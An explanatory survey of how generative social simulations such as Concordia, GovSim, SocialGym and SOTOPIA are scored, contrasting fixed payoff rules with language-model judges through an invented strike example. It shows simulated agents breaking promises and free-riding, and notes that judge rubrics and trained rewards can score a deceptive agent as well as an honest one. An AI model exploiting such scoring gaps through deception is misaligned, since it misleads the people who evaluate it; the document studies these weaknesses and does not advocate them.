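# Language-model judges and fixed payoff rules for scoring generative social simulations

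## What is scored in a generative social simulation, and where can a language model enter the scoring?

A generative social simulation is a computer simulation of social interaction in which language models play the characters and usually also produce the events. Social scientists have built simulated societies for decades, a practice called agent-based modelling, but the people in those older models mostly followed simple rules written by a programmer or chose whichever action maximised a reward. A character driven by a language model can haggle, make a promise, or spread a rumour about a neighbour. The output is as much a story as a dataset, so anyone who wants to measure how well a character did, or how cooperative a group was, has to turn that story into a number.

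Researchers score these simulations in two main ways. They can fix a formula in advance, called a payoff rule, that turns recorded choices or quantities into each character's score. Or they can give the written record of the simulation to another language model, called a model judge, and ask it for a score or a verdict. In working systems, the two methods overlap. This section uses Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind, to show where.

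### Agents, game master and transcript

*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) introduced Concordia, which takes its structure from tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons. In those games, each player says what their character tries to do, and a game master says what happens as a result. In Concordia, the players and the game master are all programs.

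The characters are called agents. Each agent has a long-term memory, which stores English sentences about its past, and software components that retrieve what is relevant to the present moment, such as its goals, its current plan and what it has just seen. The components combine these pieces into a prompt, and a language model continues the text with what such a person would do next. Vezhnevets and colleagues stress that nothing in this process resembles a utility function. The agent does not compare possible futures and pick the one with the highest payoff, although it may behave as if it did when its prompt describes a calculating person. So the experimenter normally scores the behaviour from outside, and an agent can do well or badly on a scale that played no part in its choices.

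The game master is the program, usually built on a language model, that determines what happens after each agent attempts an action. It tracks the state of the world, gives each agent its observations, and resolves conflicts when two agents attempt incompatible actions. It also maintains grounded variables, Concordia's term for quantities, such as money or votes, that the experimenter chooses to track. If an agent tries to spend more money than it has, the game master can block the payment.

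Observations, attempts and events are all English text, so each episode, or complete run of a scenario, produces a written transcript of what the characters said and did. A model judge reads this transcript.

The Concordia library has changed since 2023. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes the current design, in which the game master, like the agents, is assembled from interchangeable components that can mix ordinary program code with calls to a language model. A designer can let the game master narrate whatever its model generates, hold it to hard-coded rules, or combine the two. How Concordia scores agents therefore depends on the scenario.

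### One action, from attempt to number

An invented example will serve here and in later sections. Five workers, Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev and Emil, must each decide whether to strike tomorrow. A worker who goes to work earns 10 and a worker who strikes earns 0. If at least three of them strike, the employer gives in and all five gain 12, whether they struck or not. On the evening before, Ana promises to strike and gives a rousing speech that brings the waverers round. In the morning she goes to work. Ben, Carla and Dev strike, and Emil, who never promised anything, works as usual. (The Concordia Contest, a 2024 competition between agents that Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe, had a strike scenario of the same general kind.)

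Ana's decision passes through four steps before it becomes a score.

An agent's action starts as an *attempt*, a statement of what the agent is trying to do. The game master asks what Ana does, and her language model answers. In Concordia, the question can call for free text, a choice from a fixed list, or a number. If it calls for free text, the model might answer, "Ana slips in through the side gate before the picket forms and starts her shift."

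The game master then produces an *event*, a sentence or two stating what actually happened. In the notation of the 2023 paper,

$$e_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^e(\mathbf{z}_t), a_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the attempt, $\mathbf{z}_t$ is the game master's current description of the world, $f^e$ is the function that formats that description into a prompt, and $p$ is the language model. The symbol $\sim$ means that the event $e_t$ is a sample from the model's possible continuations, so two runs with the same attempt in the same situation can part ways at this point. The game master may also have good reason to overrule the attempt. If the description of the world includes a locked side gate, Ana should not get in. Suppose the gate is open and the event reads: "Ana clocks in at seven. From her bench she can hear the others chanting."

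The *recorded fact* comes next. It is an entry that a program can use, such as "Ana: worked". Turning free text into such an entry is called extraction. When the agent has chosen from a fixed list, code can copy the choice without interpreting it. A free-text answer has to be interpreted, and a language model is the obvious choice for that. The sentence above is easy to interpret. It would be harder if the game master had written that Ana clocked in and then sat at her bench all morning with her arms folded. The payoff rule has no entry for that, so the person or program doing the extraction has to choose between working and striking.

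The last step is to assign the *number*. Ana worked and three others struck, so she receives 10 + 12 = 22 under the payoff rule. A model judge could instead skip the recorded fact, read the whole transcript, and rate Ana's cooperativeness out of ten. It might mark her down for the broken promise or up for the speech, depending on its instructions and tendencies.

A language model can perform any of the last three steps, and the label on the final step does not show what performed the earlier ones. A web application from the United Nations University, which lets people run Concordia without writing code, offers most of the possible arrangements. It is built on Concordia 2.4.0 (United Nations University, *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source*, 2026). Its documentation lists an option that restricts agents to named actions such as COOPERATE, and a game master that applies payoffs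 to those choices as in a textbook game. It also lists a tool that uses a language model after the simulation ends to extract the history of variables such as morale or budget from the log. Another tool uses a language model to write an assessment of how effective the team was.

"Fixed rules" and "model judge" are the two ends of a range. At one end, Ana picks WORK from a list, code stores the choice, and a formula returns 22. The only language model that affects her score is the one that chose for her and for the other four. At the other end, a judge reads the story and returns a mark, without any recorded facts. Much actual scoring falls between them. A scenario can apply an exact formula to facts that a language model extracted from prose, and I would not call the result a fixed-rule score without mentioning the extraction. Code can also keep careful accounts that a model judge then reads.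 Smith and colleagues write that each contest environment used a reward model, based on a language model, to score agents on the outcomes the game master had generated.

An error in one step carries into later steps, and a payoff rule cannot correct an event that the game master got wrong. If the game master loses track of the side gate and writes that Ana joined the picket line, the rule will correctly compute 12 for a strike that she never tried to join.

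Narration errors of this kind do occur, and they happen before any scoring method is applied. Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, built 200 short two-person scenarios in Concordia and ran them on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The game master sometimes dropped facts when it condensed observations and actions into an event statement. In one case it lost a character's belief about his sister, then generated consequences that no longer fitted the situation. When the same model rated how well such consequences matched the action and the scenario, on a scale from 1 to 5, no average exceeded 2.11. This is thin evidence about how often current systems fail, because the model is now old, the same model did most of the grading, and only two people checked its grades.

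An event in a simulation can be wrong only if it conflicts with other text, which may be the attempt that prompted it, facts established earlier, or the designer's rules. There is no world outside the text to check the event against, and normally whatever the game master writes is what happened. This is one reason to keep a record of all four steps. With only the event and the score, nobody can tell whether an attempt failed because of an obstacle in the simulated world, such as a locked gate, or because the game master made a mistake.

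### Four things a score may stand for

Even if every step has gone well, what the score should measure is still unsettled. The strike example was set up so that the possible measures give different results.

*Individual return* is what one agent got out of the episode. Ana's is 22, the most any worker can get under these rules. Ben, Carla and Dev, who kept their agreement, got 12 each.

*Group welfare* is how well everyone did taken together. The simplest version is the sum, which is 80 here. But a sum ignores who holds what, and other group measures exist. Dizaji (2024), in *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills*, used three in a simulated economy of house builders whose agents learned by trial and error: productivity, equality, and the position of the worst-off. More house building went with higher productivity and with lower equality, so a reader who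 saw only one of the two would have got half the story. (He ran each setting once, so the pattern may not be robust, but the measures can come apart whether or not it is.)

*Share of cooperators* is the fraction of agents who took the cooperative action, here three out of five, or 60%. In the strike, this share mostly does not move together with group welfare, though people tend to assume it does. Each additional striker lowers the sum by 10, except the third, who makes the employer give in and so raises it from 30 to 80. If Emil had joined the strike too, the share would have risen to 80% and the sum would have fallen from 80 to 70, because he would have lost a day's wage after the employer had already given in. Both figures are cooperation metrics, meant to show how cooperative the agents were, but they would rank these two outcomes in opposite order.

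*Quality of conduct* is how well an agent behaved, meaning whether it was honest, fair, considerate and true to its word. No formula over "worked" and "struck" can express it, since Ana and Emil have identical entries and identical returns. They differ by a promise that appears only in the transcript. Even with the transcript, the verdict is not obvious, because Ana deceived her colleagues but her speech may also be the reason the strike succeeded. Somebody has to write down how much the deception and the speech's effect each count before a judge, human or model, can apply a consistent standard.

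Only some published work keeps these measures separate. Smith and colleagues define an ideal score by the proportion of agents who play cooperatively together, use individual returns for the contest ranking, and separately have a language model rate agents from 1 to 5 on traits such as fairness and empathy. When a report states that an agent "is more cooperative", the reader first needs to know which of these measures went up.

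### Who wants the score

The relevant meaning depends on why somebody built the simulation. Vezhnevets and colleagues sort the users of such systems into three groups, adapting the game designer Ron Edwards's classification of role-playing gamers.

The people they call Evaluationists want to compare AI systems. They need standard scenarios, repeatable procedures and a measure of success that ranks the systems unambiguously. A score has to mean the same thing for every system. If two agents in Ana's position both go to work while three others strike, both should get 22, even if one writes a better excuse. This favours fixed rules, but an Evaluationist may also want to compare systems on honesty, which the payoff table doesn't measure.

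Dramatists want a good story, with coherence, feeling, and characters who develop, so Ana's 22 is nearly useless to them. Her speech followed by her quiet walk through the side gate may well be the best scene in the episode. A reader has to judge whether the scene works, so any score for a Dramatist has to come from a person or a model judge.

Simulationists want to learn about real societies, so they need a number that corresponds to something outside the simulation. For instance, strikes in the model should gather support and collapse under the conditions in which real ones do. Simulationists may therefore care about the 60% turnout and not about Ana's score. A payoff rule poses a further difficulty for them. Vezhnevets and colleagues argued in 2023 that generative simulation is attractive partly because the modeller need not specify payoffs at the outset, whereas game theory requires the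 modeller to know, or assume, how individual choices combine into rewards. The "12 for everyone once three strike" in the example is such an assumption. It makes scoring easy, but it decides in advance something that a student of labour disputes might have run the simulation to find out.

The same software can serve all three groups, but the 2025 paper argues that a single scenario cannot serve them equally well, and the strike example supports this. A game master set up for drama might lock the side gate at the last moment, because the scene is better with Ana caught between the picket and the foreman. That is a reasonable choice for a storyteller, but in a contest Ana's designers would lose 10 points if she then joined the strike, for reasons unrelated to their agent.

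## How do fixed payoff rules turn a simulated story into a score?

A payoff rule uses very little of the story. In the strike example it uses five entries, one per worker, each reading either "struck" or "worked". The formula doesn't use the speech, the promise or the walk through the side gate, though these could fill pages of transcript. The designer has to extract the entries from the simulation reliably and decide the payoff for each combination.

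### From a choice to a number between 0 and 1

The designer first picks what to record. The cleanest option is a choice from a fixed list, such as STRIKE or WORK. Other scenarios track a quantity, such as coins held or tons of fish caught, and update it after every event.

A validity check comes next, because language models sometimes name an option that does not exist or try to spend money they do not have. In Concordia, as Vezhnevets and colleagues describe it, the game master tells the agent that its action was invalid. A program can then ask again or replace the bad answer with a default, which can change the agent's score even though the agent did not choose it. Suppose Emil's model returns garbled text on the morning of the strike and the program records "no action". This could count as striking, because he has not gone to work. A designer could also reasonably make WORK the default,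 because he goes to work on every other day of the year. With Ben, Carla and Dev out on strike, Emil gets 12 under one default and 22 under the other.

Once the entries are valid, a formula takes over. Let $x_i$ be 1 if worker $i$ strikes and 0 if that worker goes to work, and let $S$ be the number of strikers. The payoff is

$$u_i = 10(1 - x_i) + 12\,[S \ge 3]$$

where the square bracket equals 1 if at least three workers strike and 0 otherwise. This gives Ana her 22 and Ben his 12.

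If the score has to stand beside scores from other scenarios, the last step is to rescale it between the lowest and highest possible values:

$$\tilde{u}_i = \frac{u_i - u_{\min}}{u_{\max} - u_{\min}}$$

A worker's lowest possible score is 0, from joining a strike that fails, and the highest is 22. Rescaling this range to run from 0 to 1 gives Ana a score of 1 and Ben 0.55. Smith and colleagues rescaled the Concordia Contest's raw scores the same way, using each scenario's theoretical minimum and maximum, and found that the average agent scored 0.426.

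Reading such a figure as "43% of the way to full cooperation" can be badly wrong, as the strike example shows. Only a worker whose colleagues strike can reach 1, so the five can never all reach it. They average 0.55 if all of them strike and 0.45 if none does, so a group that averaged 0.43 in this invented scenario would have done slightly worse than if nobody had struck. Rescaling puts different scenarios on one scale, but the same number can still mean different things in each of them.

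### Schelling's two curves

Many of these rules descend from the work of the economist Thomas Schelling, whom Smith and colleagues name as the inspiration for their contest scenarios. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) starts from hockey players who would not wear a helmet while the others went without, although many of them would have welcomed a rule requiring everyone to wear one. Schelling called this a binary choice with externalities, meaning that each person chooses between two options and that choice affects the others.

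With many people such situations can become hopelessly complicated, so Schelling simplified. Everybody faces the same payoffs, and a person's payoff depends only on their own choice and on how many others choose each way. It makes no difference who the others are or in what order they decide. The whole situation then fits on a chart with two curves, one for each choice, plotted against the number of others who cooperate. For the strike, the two curves are the two right-hand columns here:

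| Others who strike | Payoff for striking | Payoff for working |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 |
| 3 or 4 | 12 | 22 |

Schelling's main case is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, where each player gets a higher payoff by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet everybody gains when others cooperate. The game also has a smallest coalition, of size $k$, whose members do better by cooperating than if nobody cooperated. In the strike $k$ is 3, since three strikers get 12 each, compared with 10 on an ordinary day. Ana and Emil do better still by staying out, which makes them what Schelling calls free riders.

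The strike is not quite a prisoner's dilemma, though, because the payoff curves cross. A worker who knows that exactly two others will strike gains by joining them. Outcomes with exactly three strikers or none are therefore stable, meaning that none of the five workers could do better by switching alone. Schelling separated problems in which the better outcome sustains itself once people confidently expect it from problems that need a contract or coercion. The strike is the first kind, so a rousing speech the evening before can make a large difference by convincing workers that enough others will join.

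His chart also shows why welfare and the share of cooperators can rank outcomes differently. The five workers together get 80 with three strikers, 60 with five and 50 with none, so the full strike ranks first by share but second by total. Schelling pointed out that a total can be highest when some people do not cooperate. In one of his numerical examples, people average 3 if everybody cooperates and 3.06 if seven-eighths do, with the cooperators getting 2.5 and the rest 7. Vaccination is his everyday example, because the risk grows with every person vaccinated, while the public's protection levels off before everybody is vaccinated.

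Somebody then has to decide who gets to be in the other eighth, and the gains go to the people who did not contribute, which a total does not show. Smith and colleagues define their ideal score as a share of cooperators, and one reason they give is that this avoids adding up different people's welfare. But that score would rank the five-person strike first, even though the strike leaves the workers 20 poorer as a group.

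### A tracked quantity: the GovSim lake

Each agent in the strike makes a single choice. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which agents change a quantity month after month. Five agents, all run by the same language model, share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch, the program carries out all the catches at once and publishes them, and the agents discuss the result freely. The remaining stock then doubles, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and fishing ends. An episode lasts at most 12 months. Two other scenarios, a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic with a different story.

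This rule implies a *sustainability threshold*, the largest total catch that leaves next month's stock no smaller than this month's. When the lake is full, the threshold is 50 tons, or 10 per agent, because the remaining 50 tons double to 100.

Piatti and colleagues compute several scores from the record of stocks and catches. *Survival time* is the number of months the lake lasts, and *survival rate* is the share of runs in which it lasts all 12. *Efficiency* compares the total catch with the best sustainable one, which is 12 months at 50 tons, or 600. If $R$ is everything the five agents caught during the episode, efficiency is

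$$1 - \frac{\max(0,\ 600 - R)}{600}$$

Agents who empty the lake in the first month catch 100 tons and score 16.7%, the same score the paper reports for several of the weaker models. Cautious agents who take 5 tons each every month sustain the lake through every run, but they catch only 300 tons and score 50%. Survival and the catch score therefore can't replace each other, and Piatti and colleagues write that no single number can track the whole state of such a game. Their equality measure also has to be read alongside the others, because agents run by Claude 3 Haiku scored 91 out of 100 for equality while destroying the resource in the first month of every run.

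The best model, GPT-4o, reached a survival rate of 53.3% and an average efficiency of 55.0%. These results are out of date, since every model in the study dates from 2024 or earlier, but researchers still use the rule. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies it to somewhat newer models and combines the measures into one number, with weights that emphasise survival and restraint. Weights that put more emphasis on feeding the fishermen might produce a different ranking.

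*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) goes further by letting the five agents propose rules, vote on them and have the software enforce them. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the survival rate of the intact community by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared under the harshest scarcity, where the harvest alone cannot support all five agents, so any system of government has little chance of scoring well on a measure that requires an intact community. In a replay of one decision, the agents passed the same proposal to remove a member 8% of the time when the preview named who would go, and 55% of the time when the removal was deferred. Code can count the votes without error, but the result depends heavily on what the designer chose to show the voters.

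### Winning by the rules: SocialGym

GovSim tests one kind of problem, while *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) includes 22 games, among them the prisoner's dilemma, bargaining, bluffing games and hidden-role games such as Werewolves, in which a secret minority tries to outlast the majority. Several games let the agents talk freely, but the rules alone decide every outcome. Ten models played 4,588 episodes, from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o down to Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. None was close to the most capable available when the paper appeared in August 2026, so the results are better evidence about scoring than about the social skills of current AI.

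At the end of an episode, the rules give each agent a raw score, such as coins or points. SocialGym then compares agents run by different models in pairs, or the two teams in hidden-role games, and the higher score wins, however small the margin. It uses these wins and losses to compute Elo ratings, in which a larger gap between two models means a higher expected win rate for the higher-rated one. Every model plays every role against the other nine, so none can raise its rating by facing only weak opponents.

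GPT-5-mini came first overall and Qwen3-1.7B last, but Qwen3-1.7B came first in a version of the board game Sheriff of Nottingham. Each round, one player is the Sheriff and the other three are merchants, who carry either honest goods or contraband and may offer a bribe. The Sheriff inspects each bag or lets it through. Sheriffs gained an average of 3.96 gold from a paid bribe and 3.16 from an inspection, so a Sheriff who wants gold should often accept the bribe. GPT-5-mini inspected only 20% of the bags that came with a bribe and collected more bribe gold per round than any other model.

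But the game ranks players by gold, and a smuggler who gets through gains about 5 gold relative to the Sheriff. A bribe that enriches both therefore leaves the Sheriff further behind the smuggler. The extra 0.80 gold does help the Sheriff against the other two merchants, but much less. Qwen3-1.7B inspected 84% of bribed bags and almost never smuggled, and both habits help it in this ranking.

The smallest model probably hadn't seen through the bribes. It also inspected 79% of the bags that came without a bribe, so it seems to have opened nearly everything. The rule rewards an agent's actions regardless of the reasons for them.

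Bargaining shows the same effect with simpler numbers. Two players take turns proposing how to split 10 tokens, and if the other refuses, both get nothing for that round. Accepting an offer of 4 tokens adds 4 to the player's own total and 10 to the pair's, but puts the player 2 further behind. Refusing adds nothing to either player's total and leaves the gap unchanged. GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of offers below half and won 56% of its games, whereas GPT-4o accepted 22% and won 76%. GPT-4o therefore played better if the aim is to finish ahead, but GPT-5-mini played better if the aim is a high total for the player or the pair.

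The relative comparison suits the four games of cooperation and coordination least well, and SocialGym keeps these out of its Elo ratings. For these games, it reports how often a model's agent got more than another agent in the same episode, and a tie does not count as a win. He and colleagues point out that this does not measure how often the players succeeded together. In the strike example, Ana would have three wins and a tie, while Ben, Carla and Dev would have no wins. If all five had struck, nobody would have had a win.

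### How objective is a rule?

A payoff rule is objective in the sense that anyone who applies it to the same entries gets the same numbers. The entries may still be wrong, or the rule may reward the wrong thing.

When a rule has a threshold, one wrong entry can change everyone's payoff. Suppose the game master wrote a vague sentence about Dev, and the extraction step recorded him as "worked" when he struck. The formula would then count only two strikers. Ben and Carla would drop from 12 to 0, Ana and Emil from 22 to 10, and Dev from 12 to 10. The total would fall from 80, the best outcome for the group, to 30, the worst. If the same step had instead misread Emil as a striker, only Emil's payoff would have changed.

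SocialGym reduces this danger by asking for each move in a fixed format that code can read. However, the engine treats a reply it cannot parse as no action, and the model takes the consequence set by the game, such as a lost die or an abstention. He and colleagues found that the engine could not use 0.6% of GPT-5-mini's replies as written, compared with 11.1% of Qwen3-1.7B's. Most of the failures came from one card-trading game, but some of a small model's apparent lack of social skill may still be trouble with the format.

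The payoff rule also leaves out Ana's promise. Schelling noted that the way a choice comes about can be part of the outcome, since a player who chooses to wear a helmet may look timid while one who must wear it does not. For the rest of his article, though, he assumed that only the choices themselves affect the payoffs, and a rule built on his model rests on the same assumption. In two SocialGym games about alliances, He and colleagues checked whether agents kept their word by having a language model label declarations of alliance and comparing them with the speaker's next vote. GPT-5-mini spared its declared ally 98% of the time, but this analysis is separate from the game and doesn't affect the agent's score.

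A designer can include promises in the payoff rule. Before the strike, the game master could ask each worker for a formal PLEDGE or NO PLEDGE, and the formula could reduce the payoff of anyone who pledges and then works. The designer would have to choose the size of the deduction, and anything below 10 would leave Ana ahead of the people she deceived. The rule would still not count a promise made in conversation unless a language model extracted it from the text.

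Talk affects a rule-based score to the extent that it changes what people do. When He and colleagues removed the discussion phase from Werewolves, GPT-5-mini's villagers won 30% of their games, compared with 96% when they could talk. Giving each player a private turn to reason instead barely helped, so the benefit came from what the others said. But payoff rules are poor at crediting the right person. Ana's speech may have earned every worker 12, yet Emil, who said nothing, receives the same 12 as she does.

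The remaining objection is that rules contain value judgements. In the Sheriff game, for example, no fact about the simulation settles whether an agent should try to be rich or to be richer than the others. Dizaji faced a similar choice when he rebuilt his economy of house builders in Concordia. Agents seemed to build most under the most collectivist form of government when the game master was set to prioritise equality, and under the most libertarian form when it was set to prioritise productivity. These runs were exploratory, but they illustrate how the designer's choice of goal can change which system appears to work best.

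Defenders of fixed rules accept all this but reply that the choices are at least visible. A critic who dislikes ranking by relative gold can take the recorded games and rank the players by total gold instead, without running anything again. (The agents might have played differently under the new rule, so this tests the scoring and not the behaviour.) In a similar check, He and colleagues recalculated their overall ranking with equal weight for each of the five families of games, because hidden-role games make up 43% of the episodes and could have skewed the result. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the old one, where 1 would mean identical order, so the choice of weights made little difference in this case.

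A published formula also lets readers catch mistakes with simple arithmetic. GovSim measures over-usage, the percentage of actions that exceed the sustainability threshold. The printed formula compares one agent's catch with the whole group's threshold, which is 50 tons when the lake is full at 100 tons. At most one of the five agents can catch more than 50 tons, so a group that ruins the lake in the first month could not score above 20%. Yet Piatti and colleagues report 38.7% for Llama-3-70B, which ruined the lake in the first month every time. Their program presumably compares each catch with a single agent's share of the threshold, which would be a more sensible rule.

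A fixed payoff rule always gives the same record the same score, but it doesn't remove the variation between episodes. When the SocialGym data were split into random halves, the rankings from hidden-role games agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reliability was only 0.55 for the two games about alliances and reputation.

He and colleagues also acknowledge that many real interactions, such as settling a disagreement or building trust over years, have no clear winner and do not reduce to a single score. A designer can still impose a rule, for instance by counting the days until two neighbours speak again, but they may speak again without having settled their disagreement.

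## How does a language model score an agent from the story?

A researcher can give a model judge the record of what the two quarrelling neighbours said and did, and ask whether they have settled their disagreement. The researcher does not have to decide in advance which recorded fact would count as a settlement, but still has to word the question, and the answer depends on how the model interprets that wording.

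In *SOTOPIA*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) developed a version of this procedure that many later tools have copied. Two characters meet for up to 20 turns, each with a private goal, such as selling a used BMW for at least $3,400. A character can speak, gesture, take a physical action, do nothing or leave. SOTOPIA has no game master, so no narrator can misreport an action. The program records each action as the agent wrote it, and every attempt counts as an event. The judge interprets the episode after it ends.

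### What the judge reads and what it returns

The judge needs the transcript and the private goal of the character it is marking, since nobody can say how well a seller did without knowing what price she wanted. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) writes this as

$$G = f_\theta(\tau, g)$$

where $\tau$ is the episode, $g$ is the private goal, $G$ is the mark for achieving it and $f_\theta$ is the judge. The $\theta$ stands for the numbers inside the model that its training has set. A different judge has a different $\theta$ and may return a different mark for the same episode. *Sotopia-RL* also uses $G$ as a reward for training agents, so the training favours whatever the judge marks highly.

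The judge may have information that the characters lacked. SOTOPIA's human raters could read both characters' goals and backgrounds, although the characters could not see each other's goals. For example, a judge shown that Ana's private goal was to avoid the picket line can identify her promise as a lie, whereas the transcript alone might suggest that she changed her mind overnight.

Some transcripts also contain results. He and colleagues, for example, had a model score their SocialGym games from text that included each game's outcome. A judge can read the winner directly from such a transcript, but in SOTOPIA it has to work out from the dialogue whether the car was sold and at what price.

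The rubric then breaks each judgement into steps. For relationships, the judge first describes the two characters' relationship before the episode, then how it changed, and then any effect on their reputation or social status. It writes this analysis in a reasoning field and a whole number from −5 to 5 in a score field, where 0 means no change. A program copies the number. The judge answers seven such questions for each of the two characters, so an episode yields 14 numbers.

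The order of the reasoning and the score can affect the result. A language model writes its answer from left to right, so the reasoning can influence the score only if it comes first. Otherwise, it can only justify a score the model has already given. Zhou and colleagues also set the judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, to 0. This makes repeated scores more consistent, but the judge can still make the same error every time.

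### Seven dimensions and one average

The table lists SOTOPIA's seven dimensions. The judge was GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. The last two columns give the correlation between its scores and the average scores of human raters, first for characters played by models and then for characters played by people.

| Dimension | Range | What the judge assesses | Models playing | People playing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
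| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the character achieved its private goal | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What the character gained or lost, now or later | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship improved or got worse | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether the behaviour was natural and in character | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | How much new and important information the character gained | 0.33 | 0.19 |
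| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether the character broke norms or laws | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Secrets | −10 to 0 | Whether the character kept private information private | 0.22 | none given |

The overall score is the mean of the seven marks. Two scales have a maximum of 0 and two have a maximum of 5, so the highest possible overall score is 40/7, or about 5.7, and the lowest is −30/7, or about −4.3. The judge gave characters played by GPT-4 an average overall score of 3.3. This is well above the midpoint of the range, which is about 0.7, though it would be low on a ten-point scale.

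*ALSO* (2026) rescales each mark to run from 0 to 1 before averaging. Every SOTOPIA scale is ten points wide, so the rescaling doesn't change the balance between dimensions. The rescaled mean equals (plain mean + 30/7) / 10, so it ranks agents in the same order as the plain mean.

The dimensions whose marks vary most between agents have the most influence on the ranking. GPT-4 had the highest average of the four models in the study, and MPT-30b-chat, a small open model, had the lowest. Goal completion and believability account for two-thirds of the gap between them, while secrets and social rules account for practically none of it. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025), which tests agents over a long series of interactions, marks all seven dimensions but concentrates on believability and goal completion because the others varied little. An overall score may therefore appear to cover secrets and social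 rules even though they have almost no influence on the ranking.

### Where the judge agreed with people

To check the judge, Zhou and colleagues sampled 222 episodes, 180 of them between two models and 42 with at least one human player. They used a qualifying test to select 43 raters from 235 applicants, and two of these raters marked each episode.

The researchers concluded that GPT-4 could stand in for human raters, with some caution, on goal completion, finances and relationships when models played the characters. When people played the characters, the researchers trusted GPT-4 only on goal completion. Its marks for knowledge and believability correlated less strongly with the human raters' marks, but its averages still fell within or close to the range the raters gave. Its marks for secrets and social rules were often well above that range.

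The human raters agreed almost perfectly on secrets, at 0.95 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, compared with only 0.16 on relationships. Personal taste therefore doesn't easily explain the judge's trouble with secrets. But the raters' average marks for secrets were never more than half a point below zero, which makes agreement easy and leaves little variation for measuring a correlation.

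The averages show the gap on social rules more clearly. People gave characters played by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 average marks of −0.36, −0.59 and −0.67. The judge's averages, over a larger set of episodes, were −0.07, −0.08 and −0.11. The human raters had worked examples in which impoliteness earned a small deduction and −10 meant a serious crime. The printed prompts for GPT-4 as judge contain no such examples and ask only about moral rules and laws, which may explain part of the difference.

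A correlation also can't show whether a judge consistently scores higher than people do, since a judge that added two points to every human score would still correlate perfectly. When GPT-4 disagreed with the human raters, it more often scored higher than lower. It gave Llama-2's characters an average of 8.10 for believability, while people gave them 4.28, though the two averages cover different sets of episodes.

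A more detailed rubric did not help. Zhou and colleagues described each band of the scale, saying for example that −5 to −3 means a relationship in serious decline. The correlation for goal completion stayed at 0.71, but it fell from 0.45 to 0.35 for believability and from 0.22 to 0.03 for secrets.

These results apply to one judge from 2023, and newer models may do better. In *Sentipolis*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted the rubric for a simulated town of 25 agents with lasting emotions and had linguists score a sample of the results. Agreement between the linguists and Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, was 0.83 overall and 0.73 for believability, where 1 is again perfect. The sample contained almost no violations of social rules, so it gave no informative measure of agreement on that dimension. Outside the sample, the judges scored the severity of violations differently. Characters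 run by Kimi-K2, a Chinese open model, averaged −2.74 on social rules from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and −1.51 from GPT-5.1.

### How later tools changed the scheme

Researchers who reuse SOTOPIA's rubric often alter it, so scores with the same name can mean different things. *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025) keeps three of the dimensions and reports the average of the two agents in a conversation. A goal score of 6 can therefore mean that both agents scored 6 or that one scored 10 and the other 2. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) prints the financial scale as 0 to 10. A judge using this scale could not show that an agent had lost money.

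*SOTOPIA-S4* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2025) made such changes an official feature. The system lets people without programming skills run simulations with two or more agents. It offers the seven dimensions by default, but users can write their own in plain English and choose the scoring range. For a job negotiation, a user might ask the judge to rate from 1 to 5 how well a candidate secured the start date they wanted. A new dimension has no comparison with human ratings unless the user makes one. The developers say they do not claim the automatic scores are better than human evaluation, and they recommend them for a quick first look at the results.

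Their own demonstration of a job negotiation uses a fixed table of points. A salary of $120,000 is worth 6,000 points to the candidate and none to the employer, while $100,000 is worth the reverse. The most agreeable candidates reached a deal 95% of the time and averaged 5,228 points. The least agreeable never reached a deal, yet their reported average was 4,180 points. It is hard to see how they earned points from offers that nobody accepted, so a points table still needs a clear rule for scoring failed talks.

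*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), a study from another field, is more cautious about the dimensions it scores. It examines models that carry out tasks in an assigned persona, and it compares the judge with three human raters on 100 pairs of answers. Based on that comparison, it treats the scores for expert depth and for following procedure as reliable measurements, uses two other dimensions only to show the direction of a change, and describes two more without numbers.

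### Marking Ana and Ben

Suppose Ana and Ben had the same private goal, to win the concession from the employer and lose as little pay as possible. A judge reads the story of the strike and applies SOTOPIA's rubric. The marks in this table are invented.

| Dimension | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 10 | 7 |
| Financial and material benefits | 3 | 1 |
| Relationship | 3 | 3 |
| Believability | 8 | 8 |
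| Knowledge | 2 | 2 |
| Social rules | −5 | 0 |
| Secrets | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Ana lied to her colleagues and Ben kept his word, but they have the same average score. Her larger gains make up for the five points she loses under social rules. She even gets the best possible mark on the secrets dimension for hiding her plan to go to work, because that dimension covers secret intentions as well as secret facts.

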